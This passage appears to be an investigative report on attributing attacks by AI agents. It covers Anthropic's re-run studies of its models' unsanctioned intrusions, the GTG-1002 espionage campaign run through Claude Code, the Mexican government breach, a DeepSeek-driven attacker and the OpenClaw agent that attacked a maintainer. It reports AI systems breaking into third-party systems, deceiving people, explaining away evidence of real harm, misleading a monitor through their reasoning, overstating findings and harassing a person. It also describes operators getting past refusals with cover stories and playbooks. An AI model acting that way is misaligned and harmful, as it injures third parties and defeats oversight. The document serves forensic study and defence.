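If an operator claims that its agent attacked by accident, investigators can rerun the same model in the same situation many times, without an order to attack, and count how often it attacks anyway. Frequent attacks make the operator's claim believable. The share of runs with an attack estimates the probability of an attack without an order, which is one of the two numbers in the likelihood ratio.

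A count of zero proves less than one might think. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, an investigator who repeated a test 1,000 times from the beginning would have a 96% chance of seeing no intrusion at all, even though nobody had ordered the original ones. (The rate is an average over many different tests, and it must have been higher in the faulty environments.)

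For its 9 September assessment, Anthropic got around this by cutting the transcripts off shortly before a harmful step, changing one detail and letting the model continue. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems.

This allowed them to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated. Just before it committed to the malicious package, they added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without the signs. If the mistaken belief had been the main cause, the attacks should have become rarer. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way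 to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

The excuse is more plausible for Opus 4.7, which was mistaken about what it was permitted to do. It accessed the real company's site in about 69% of re-runs, and evidence that the company had existed for years made no difference. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model had stopped by itself after recognising a real company, which Anthropic had called encouraging in July. When researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time if every ten actions gave it an independent chance to stop, but it might never stop if its decisions depend heavily on one another. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

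A separate experiment found a much higher rate. Mythos 5 did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 simulated runs. The runs used new scenarios rather than replays of the PyPI incident. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The sampling error is only about six percentage points either way, so the main doubt is whether the scenarios resemble anything outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, in AISI's test on the live internet. The two tests differed in many ways, but the gap is a reason to distrust any single rate.

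Another weakness of re-running an incident is that the model may realise it is in a test. In Anthropic's 150 runs, Mythos 5 did severe harm only when it had written, correctly, that the systems, or at least the people, were fake. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the model in simulated copies of AISI's incident. Their *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that it often attacked even where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the excuse that the model knew it was only a test. Newer Claude models did better in re-runs, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether to credit better training or the models' awareness that they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

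A victim state could rarely do any of this. It would need the weights of the exact version, or a provider willing to run it. Two of the four Claude models were an early version and an internal research model. The state would also need the harness, the instructions and everything the model had read up to the chosen point, which for Mythos 5 could mean well over a thousand actions. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, the victim could download the weights but would have to guess the instructions, which are what is in dispute. A re-run with innocent instructions would then show only that the attack *could* have happened without an order. The rival could offer to re-run the model itself, but it could pick a version or setting that gives a convenient result.

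### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By 31 August it blamed two alignment problems as well as poor security, though it had not yet decided whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

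Anthropic changed how it used the transcripts of the first three incidents, although the transcripts themselves had not changed and the July report had already quoted Mythos 5's "NOT okay". It now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had since shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. When researchers paused the run and asked Mythos 5 about real-world harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note. Together with the re-runs, this is fairly strong evidence that the stated belief was at least partly an excuse. AISI's incident may also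 have contributed to this change, because it involved the same model and misconfiguration could not explain it.

The September judgement deserves more trust than the July one, partly because more work went into it. The July version also suited Anthropic, which used it to contrast its own incidents with OpenAI's, whereas the September one came with a damaging admission. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one without certain exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. Its tests had shown a small decline in alignment in that version, within the normal variation, but employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. The admission bears on whether the operator was careless, and no victim could have found this information in a log.

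The explanation given in July was still partly right. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up its task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. When researchers gave the research model a working way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Under either explanation, nobody ordered the intrusions. Closing the open connection would have been enough if it had been the whole problem, but a model that explains away warnings could do the same thing elsewhere.

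### Evidence chosen by the suspect

A victim cannot fully rely on records that the suspect has selected, even if the suspect is honest. Anthropic wanted to find intrusions, but its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the January case. The company discovered the gap only while assembling material for METR, whose researchers had also examined OpenAI's transcripts.

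Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, even if its designers had not known what to look for.

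Claude may also be misled by the reasoning in the transcripts it reads. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. The large search did find this incident, but investigators who use AI readers should also have them examine the actions without the reasoning.

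METR's agreed review could fix some of this. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for cases the company missed, and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. METR could therefore ask what people knew, which fell outside the agreed questions at OpenAI. Irregular's network logs, if they survive, would help check both companies' accounts. The Decoder reports that METR also thinks outside investigators need to run the models themselves and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

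The public may not be able to check the result. In a different review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. A hostile government would have stronger reasons to withhold evidence and might not allow even that disclosure.

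The METR agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. On 23 November, four months after Anthropic found the first three intrusions, METR's *Updates* page listed no report on them, although the page does not include everything METR publishes.

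## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that people were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Unlike the intrusions of 2026, this attack was ordered by people, which Anthropic could tell because those people gave their instructions through its own product. Who they were is much less certain to anyone outside the company.

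The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which the company calls the attackers GTG-1002. They targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying targets. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

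### What people decided

The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed these to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign, and the full report describes four kinds:

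| Human decision | What Claude had done by then | Operator's time in Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and enter it | nothing | not given |
| Approve the break-in | scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit | 2–10 minutes |
| Authorise the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems | collected the credentials | not given |
| Approve which data to take | searched a database and sorted its contents by intelligence value | 5–20 minutes |

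Claude worked for one to four hours in the break-in example and two to six hours in the database example, so the operator's share of the time was small. That matters little for responsibility, since someone who spends five minutes approving a theft has still directed it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the case, adds that a person also directed the final download to the attackers' machine.

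People did not approve every harmful step. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access before the operator reviewed anything. Of the five explanations for the grid attack, "ordered" fits this campaign as a whole, but "approved in broad terms" probably better describes the creation of the hidden account.

### Prompts and approvals as evidence

The operators' entry of a target is the closest thing to an order. GTG-1002's operators picked each organisation before Claude did anything, whereas OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves while working on a test.

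The operators also lied to Claude, claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be doing defensive testing. A false statement in the instructions doesn't prove bad intent by itself, because the operator may believe it. Anthropic, for example, wrongly told its own models that their test environment had no internet access. But people know who employs them, and investigators can check a story like this one by asking the target whether it hired anyone to test its systems. A deliberate lie also suggests that the operators expected Claude to refuse if it understood the purpose.

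The approvals show that somebody saw what the agent had found and told it to continue. An operator with these messages on record can hardly claim that the agent moved from reconnaissance to theft unnoticed. A program could send approvals automatically, so an investigator would want further signs of a person. The usage logs contain one, since activity mostly kept to office hours and stopped at weekends, while an unattended agent could have run at any time.

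Anthropic's report reproduces none of these messages. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complains that outsiders still don't know how often humans had to intervene. The claim that people directed the attack is still easy to believe, because Anthropic was presenting the campaign as a milestone in AI autonomy and had little reason to exaggerate the human part. A campaign against some 30 valuable targets under a false identity is also hard to explain as an accident.

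The targets' own logs would have shown very little of this. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, a review of cases from early 2026, reports that commands from an AI look like those of a skilled human, and that victims' own defences uncovered none of the operations it covers. At its peak Claude made several requests a second, which shows that a machine was doing the work but not that someone had ordered it. OpenAI's agents also worked faster than people could, and nobody had ordered their attack. A target might have noticed a pause of a few minutes before the break-in, but it could not have known whether an operator was reading a report or the agent was busy elsewhere. No single target could see the whole target list.

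Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A transcript is therefore good evidence of what the operator asked for but weaker evidence of what the agent stole. Investigators have to check claims of theft against the victims' logs. Anthropic also has evidence that the attackers handed their access to other teams after the first intrusions, and it could see what those teams did only if they used Claude.

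An account may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The prompts would still prove that somebody directed those attacks, but the account would be in the name of the company whose key was stolen.

### Whether the Chinese state was behind it

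Anthropic's full report states without qualification that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, while the summary presents this as an assessment made "with high confidence". Neither gives the evidence for it. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, noted this omission within days. It also quoted Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, who had not seen the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

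Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the evidence linking the campaign to the Chinese state. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had more evidence that it could not disclose.

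The working hours are weak evidence because they only count as office hours once investigators choose a time zone, and China is in the same time zone as Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia. The holiday narrows this down somewhat, though a careful impostor could observe it too. Neither clue shows whether the operators worked for a ministry or a private contractor. The targets don't prove much more, because many intelligence services would be interested in large technology companies and foreign governments.

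An overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence if it involved a server that only one group had ever used, but a rented address that many criminals had used would be almost worthless. Anthropic has not published the details of the overlap. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other organisations can search for in their logs. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism and contrasts the report with one by CISA and its foreign partners, which gave detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign. Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps those partners defend themselves, but everyone else has to take the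 attribution on trust.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers had chosen an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, when they could use private models of their own. Saade suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job. Anthropic's 2026 report describes another group, probably working for the Russian state, that also ran its espionage through Claude and had no obvious wish for publicity.

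That Russian case also shows how much more Anthropic can publish. The company gave one operator's handle, named the group's malware, and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods two months earlier. Outsiders can compare such details with their own records.

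Others have since repeated the attribution to China without publishing evidence of their own. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (November 2025) called the campaign an operation of the People's Republic of China, relying on Anthropic's report. On a witness form for the hearing that followed, Graham (2025), who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, called it "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, is more cautious and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" actor, which could also mean a criminal or contractor acting without government orders. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", but this may not mean it had become less certain,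 because it uses "suspected" for state groups in general there.

These statements should count as one source, just as reports from several security companies studying the same malware sample should. On the public evidence, it seems likely that the operators were Chinese. State sponsorship is plausible, but the claim rests mostly on Anthropic's word, and the company's skill at reading its own logs does not necessarily make it good at identifying foreign intelligence services.

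The scale of an operation is also weaker evidence of who ran it than it used to be. Klein thought that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people, which in 2025 suggested a well-funded organisation. Less than a year later, Anthropic wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Reports differ on how many people breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* attributes the breach to one person, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Both rely on Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, including conversations with Claude.

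The prompts leave little doubt about intent. The attacker wrote in Spanish and posed as a bug bounty tester, someone organisations pay to find flaws. According to Claims Journal (2026), Claude objected when the instructions called for deleting logs and command history, because a real tester would need to document the work. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards. The request to delete logs is better evidence of intent than the cover story, because a tester might misunderstand what a contract permits but would have no reason to hide from the client.

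The prompts also show what the attacker wanted. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that the attacker repeatedly asked where else to find government identities and related data. Those questions are consistent with the theft, which by Gambit's count included 195 million identities and tax records.

One part of the attack is harder to attribute to the operator. The security company Dragos helped Gambit analyse an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area, and examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly scripts that the AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker told Claude to gather information across the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to industrial equipment, decided on its own that the server was a valuable target, and tried large numbers of passwords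 on it without success. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had previously planned to target industrial systems.

If a password had worked and the water supply had then failed, the prompts would have shown that the operator directed the intrusion, but not whether the operator wanted the water supply to fail. Investigators would need to know whether the operator had read Claude's plan for the industrial server and let Claude continue. Broad approval raises the same problem in the grid example.

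Even with all this material, nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. The operator's words revealed their language, purpose and guilty conscience, but identifying them by name would take other evidence, such as payment details or the addresses they logged in from. Anthropic may have some of this evidence. Schneier reports in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved.

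### The operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned more about an attacker who used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, through an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. The attacker controlled the agent through Telegram messages. In response to one, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of an isolated folder. This exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including target lists, access keys, command history and logs of the agent's sessions.

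Unit 42 could recover only one operator instruction, the initial task, from the logs of a session on 7 May 2026. The agent first tried a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations online, identified one vulnerable version and failed to break in. It then decided that Langflow was a poor target, searched for a better flaw and chose n8n, a program for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 n8n systems in China, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. This attempt also failed, because the exploit needed an upload form that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent found none.

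The agent therefore made choices that GTG-1002's operators had kept for themselves. It picked both the flaw and the victims, and nobody appears to have approved the move from searching to attacking. The operator still directed the attack by equipping the agent with hacking tools and a jailbreaking routine and setting it to work. But because the agent picked the victims, the operator's instructions might not explain why a particular victim was attacked.

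The workspace also helps separate the agent's work from the person's. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes an autonomous agent attacking 460 targets. Unit 42 reports that this total includes attacks the operator carried out by hand, and that all the confirmed successes were manual. They included stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The operator spent several days on a Malaysian government body and took more trouble to hide there, which suggests the operator chose that victim deliberately.

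Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, and gives two aliases, knaithe and KnYuan. As evidence, it cites the operator's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, which included maintaining a tool that collects news of new vulnerabilities. Unit 42 alleges no state role and describes the operator as an opportunist, which fits the indiscriminate scanning of Chinese systems. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) is dated 30 July, so the aliases were public within twelve weeks of the May session.

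The operator took precautions such as sending traffic for American models through a middleman and turning off local storage of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent. Turning off local storage did not affect OpenAI's own records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, its systems had refused requests and disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. A provider can therefore confirm part of a case even when the operator kept no copy of the conversations.

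### When the attacker runs the model

The Zhuhai operator still used a provider, since the agent reached DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own servers. DeepSeek presumably received the prompts, although a foreign investigator might struggle to get them. But the model's weights are free to download, so an attacker with enough hardware could have run it without a provider.

Attackers who host only the chat interface control their prompt history, but the provider of a commercial model still receives every prompt. In a later report on related attacks in Mexico and Ecuador, Unit 42 found that the attackers had put NextChat, an open-source interface for several models, on their own server and used it with commercial models. They also left the server exposed, so researchers could see the prompt history anyway.

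If the model runs on machines the attacker controls, there is no AI company that might notice the attack and close the account. Investigators also lose the payment records and login addresses that could lead to a name. A cloud company that rents out the hardware may know who pays the bill, but would not normally keep the prompts. The most serious loss for judging how humans directed the model is the independent copy of the transcript. Without it, investigators could see a target list, a cover story or an approval only if they obtained the attacker's own files.

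Agents produce a lot of such files. GTG-1002's framework had Claude document the systems it found, the credentials it stole and the progress of each attack, so that another operator could take over. An intelligence service that broke into a machine holding these files, or police who seized it, might learn more than they would from a human hacker's computer. They would have a harder time showing the files were genuine, though, because no provider could confirm them and the accused state could say its accuser had written them.

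The Mexican and Zhuhai cases probably make this look easier than it is. In the Zhuhai case, researchers could read the operator's logs only because the agent had exposed them by mistake. Check Point reports that every operation in its review came to light through an attacker's error or a provider's monitoring. When there is no provider to monitor the system, investigators have to rely on the attacker's errors, and a military cyber command is likely to make fewer of them than a lone opportunist.

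## The OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer

On 11 February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code. The attack did little harm compared with a breach of government databases, but it raised the same question of whether someone had ordered it. Shambaugh had only the agent's public actions and, later, the word of an anonymous operator, whereas researchers in the Zhuhai case could read the attacker's files.

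### The refusal and the attack

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of Shambaugh's four posts about the case, explains that Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person is involved and can show they understand it. Shambaugh later added that he had reserved this task for beginners. The maintainers would have rejected the change anyway, because the speed gain varied too much between machines.

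The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a language model to a computer's files, command line and messaging apps. Willison (2026) spotted the likely link to OpenClaw on 12 February, partly from the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile.

In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent wrote that it had looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub, found that he had contributed similar speed-ups, written and published the attack, and posted a link to it under the refused request. By its account, about two hours passed between submitting the code and the public fight. It mentioned no instruction from a person, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because it did not list the messages it had received.

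### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh asked his readers to help analyse the agent's habits, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The record, published in his third post on The Shamblog, shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack about eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

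Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence against a person doing all the work by hand, but it barely helps determine whether an operator ordered the attack, because an operator could have sent one message in the eighth hour and left the agent to do the rest. The record would look the same with or without that message, so the record's likelihood ratio for an order is close to 1.

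He also plotted the activity by time of day, but thought the result mostly reflected when American users were awake, since the agent was often replying to other people. An agent's active hours are therefore a poor clue to its operator's location if it mostly replies to others. They were somewhat more useful in the Claude Code espionage campaign, where the operators started the work themselves.

### What the operator said

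The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog quotes the operator's statement at length. The operator described the agent as a social experiment and had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog about its work, and schedule its own routine checks of GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

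The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But one sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences make it fairly clear that a "not" is missing, but an investigator should ask the operator to confirm this.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The version the operator published described the agent as "a scientific programming God". It included instructions not to stand down when right, to push back against people or AIs who tried to bully the agent, and to champion free speech. It also included "Don't be an asshole" and a preference for "charm over cruelty". It did not call for attacks on people and contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

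The agent separately published the same text without its last few lines. Both copies appeared after the attack, on a blog that the operator could edit, so they don't prove what the file contained on 11 February.

Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without an order or approval | 75% | activity day and night; research and writing too fast for a person; an apology afterwards and no further attacks |
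| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | an anonymous account that nobody can verify; six days of silence; the ability to message the agent throughout |
| A person wrote the attack and posed as an AI | 5% | no earlier attack of this type; a study attributing 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to people posing as bots |

The last two explanations both involve a person deciding on the attack. Shambaugh's odds for them add up to a 25% chance of a directed attack, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale.

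Much of his evidence for the first explanation only counts against the third, because an agent under orders would be just as likely to write fast and work through the night. The operator's denial doesn't help much either, since a guilty operator would probably deny it too. The apology and the lack of further attacks are better evidence against a deliberate troll, though a troll who wanted attention had already got plenty.

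The 75% therefore depends heavily on how plausible it seemed in February 2026 that an agent would do this unprompted. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents later that year make that seem more plausible, because those agents also went well beyond what anyone had asked them to do.

Shambaugh did not divide the 75% further, but he distinguished between the operator writing a combative SOUL.md and the agent gradually making the file more combative itself. He suspected a mixture of the two. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. In either case, the operator was careless and kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

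### What the machine would have shown

Data on the operator's machine could probably have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. But Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted both the virtual machine and the rented server.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out what such a machine contains. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux computer, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. Almost everything of interest was in one hidden folder:

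| Evidence | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|
| Configuration, including the model and permissions | `openclaw.json` and its older backup copies |
| Personality and rules | `SOUL.md` and related text files |
| Memory | `MEMORY.md`, dated daily notes and a search database |
| Messages, tool calls and some reasoning | a transcript file for each session |
| Scheduled tasks | `cron/jobs.json` and a history of runs |

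The transcripts are the richest source. They record each tool call with its result, and the text and time of each user message. Messages sent through Telegram also carry the sender's display name, handle and account number, which could help identify an anonymous operator. Deleting a session through OpenClaw only renames its transcript.

OpenClaw also keeps a running log outside this folder. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. Investigators have to collect this log quickly, because OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. By the time Rathbun's operator came forward, the log from the day of the attack might have been gone even if the machine had survived.

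The transcripts might also have shown who wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md. They record changes the agent makes with its file tools, but not changes a person makes directly in a text editor. If a complete set of transcripts had contained no edit adding the line about not standing down, the operator would have been its likely author.

Two features of the transcripts could mislead an investigator. An OpenClaw agent can start helper agents, and its instructions to a helper appear in the helper's transcript as messages from a "user". An investigator who doesn't trace these messages back to the parent agent could mistake them for a person's orders. The transcript can also contain reasoning and tool results that OpenClaw never showed the operator, so an attack plan in a transcript on the operator's disk does not prove that the operator read the plan, let alone approved it.

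### Four ways to classify an act

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's acts into four classes: those the user instructed directly, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent began on its own, and those that are indeterminate because the evidence doesn't show which of the other three applies.

They did not study the Rathbun case, but their classes fit it fairly well. If the operator's statement is true, the acts fall out as follows:

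| Act | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a blog | instructed | the operator told the agent to write one |
| Offering code to Matplotlib | interpreted | the operator asked for bug fixes in scientific software but apparently chose no project |
| Researching and attacking Shambaugh | interpreted or begun by the agent | the operator had told it to blog and to answer comments as it liked, but not to attack anyone |
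| Apologising | indeterminate | the operator told the agent to be more professional, but it is unclear whether this came before the apology |

The attack itself has to be classified as indeterminate unless the operator's word is accepted. A transcript could change this. If it showed an order from the operator between the refusal and the attack, the attack would count as instructed. If it showed a scheduled check of GitHub, followed by the agent deciding to retaliate, the attack would belong in one of the two middle classes.

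The boundary between those two is unclear here. Permission to reply doesn't seem to extend to researching a stranger's history and attacking their character. But a hostile blog post could reasonably be called an interpretation of "respond how you want", especially from an agent with instructions to push back, and a court or a government might disagree about how much the operator had left open.

A scheduled task may also stem from an operator's instruction. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to set up its own reminders, so a check that ran at three in the morning without a new message still resulted from that instruction. Investigators have to find out who created the schedule as well as what triggered the act.

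### Why a complete record may not explain the choice

Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even after holding constant every variable they controlled. The same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes changed a file of periodic checks. They say this happens because the model chooses its words partly at random, the text it receives differs slightly from run to run as OpenClaw's memory files change, and outside services return different answers.

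Suppose investigators had recovered Rathbun's whole machine and rerun the hours after the refusal 100 times without an order, much as Anthropic did with its own incidents. Suppose the agent had attacked Shambaugh in five of those reruns, but in only one of 100 reruns with the line about not standing down removed. The investigators still couldn't say why the agent attacked on 11 February when 95 of the first 100 reruns ended without an attack, and part of the reason may be chance.

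The agent's recorded reasoning may not fill this gap. OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider returns, which for some leading models is a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that investigators cannot read. Even the full text may omit what influenced the model.

*No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, notes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. The paper also says that events moved too fast for human oversight, but this understates the operator's responsibility. OpenClaw can hold risky actions until a person approves them, and this operator had told the agent not to ask.

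### Finding the account with a canary

Shambaugh got a statement only because the operator volunteered one. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the operator's account while an agent is still active, even though the victim and the provider each hold only part of the evidence. It relies on a canary, distinctive content that someone plants where the agent will read it. The protocol has four steps:

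1. **Planting.** An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary in a message to the agent or in a place it is likely to visit.
2. **Time window.** It notes when the agent read the canary and allows a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. **Log search.** It sends the canary and the time window to the providers, who search the text that their models received during that period.
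4. **Return of an account.** A provider with matches produces a ranked list of sessions and the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend an account, or give the details to the investigators through legal process.

GitHub could easily have planted a canary in a reply to Rathbun, because the agent regularly checked GitHub for mentions of itself and answered comments.

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference code. A six-character code made of letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. If a provider has logged a million calls in the time window and each contains one random code, the chance that any of them matches the canary by coincidence is about 1 in 2,200.

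Real calls can contain long web pages with many codes. With 1,000 random codes in each call, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 37%. A twelve-character code would reduce that chance to about 1 in 4.7 billion, so investigators should use longer codes.

A genuine match could also lead to the wrong person, because other AI systems may read the same page. Shambaugh was asking several chatbots to research his case at the time, so a code planted in the public discussion could have led investigators to his own account. They would do better to plant different codes on several occasions and look for a session that read each one and then posted the agent's reply.

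### Canaries that survive rewriting

In experiments where nobody tried to remove the strings, Chocron and colleagues used exact-string search to find every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a set of hacking exercises. An operator can easily defeat this search by having another program reword everything before it reaches the provider's model.

To trace operators who try to evade detection, the researchers therefore build canaries into the content that the agent needs. The canaries could be a web page's purpose, layout and style, or the topic of a phone call and the caller's mood. Each property is common on its own, so the investigators secretly choose a combination from a list of about 30. The provider uses a classifier to look for sessions with enough of the chosen properties. Rewording the content leaves most of these properties intact, and an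 operator who removes them also removes information that the agent may need.

The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent solving hacking exercises. They planted five properties and counted a match if the classifier found at least three in a conversation, or four in the other two settings:

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
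|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the attacker knows the full list of possible properties but not which ones the investigators chose, and tries to change every one it finds. This worked well in conversations, where each property appears in few places. A web page's purpose is harder to disguise because it appears repeatedly in headings, menus and text.

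How much the rewriting would hurt the attacker is less clear than the researchers suggest. With nine planted properties, targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the conversations, which could hamper a scammer, but it left 84.7% of the marked conversations detectable. The researchers did not measure such losses for the five-property test, in which the evasion succeeded.

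Even a low false-match rate can produce many innocent matches. If a million conversations are active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces 15,000 innocent matches for one real one. A stricter test, which required six of nine properties, had a false-match rate of 0.20%. It would still produce about 2,000 innocent matches, and it found only 79.0% of the marked conversations.

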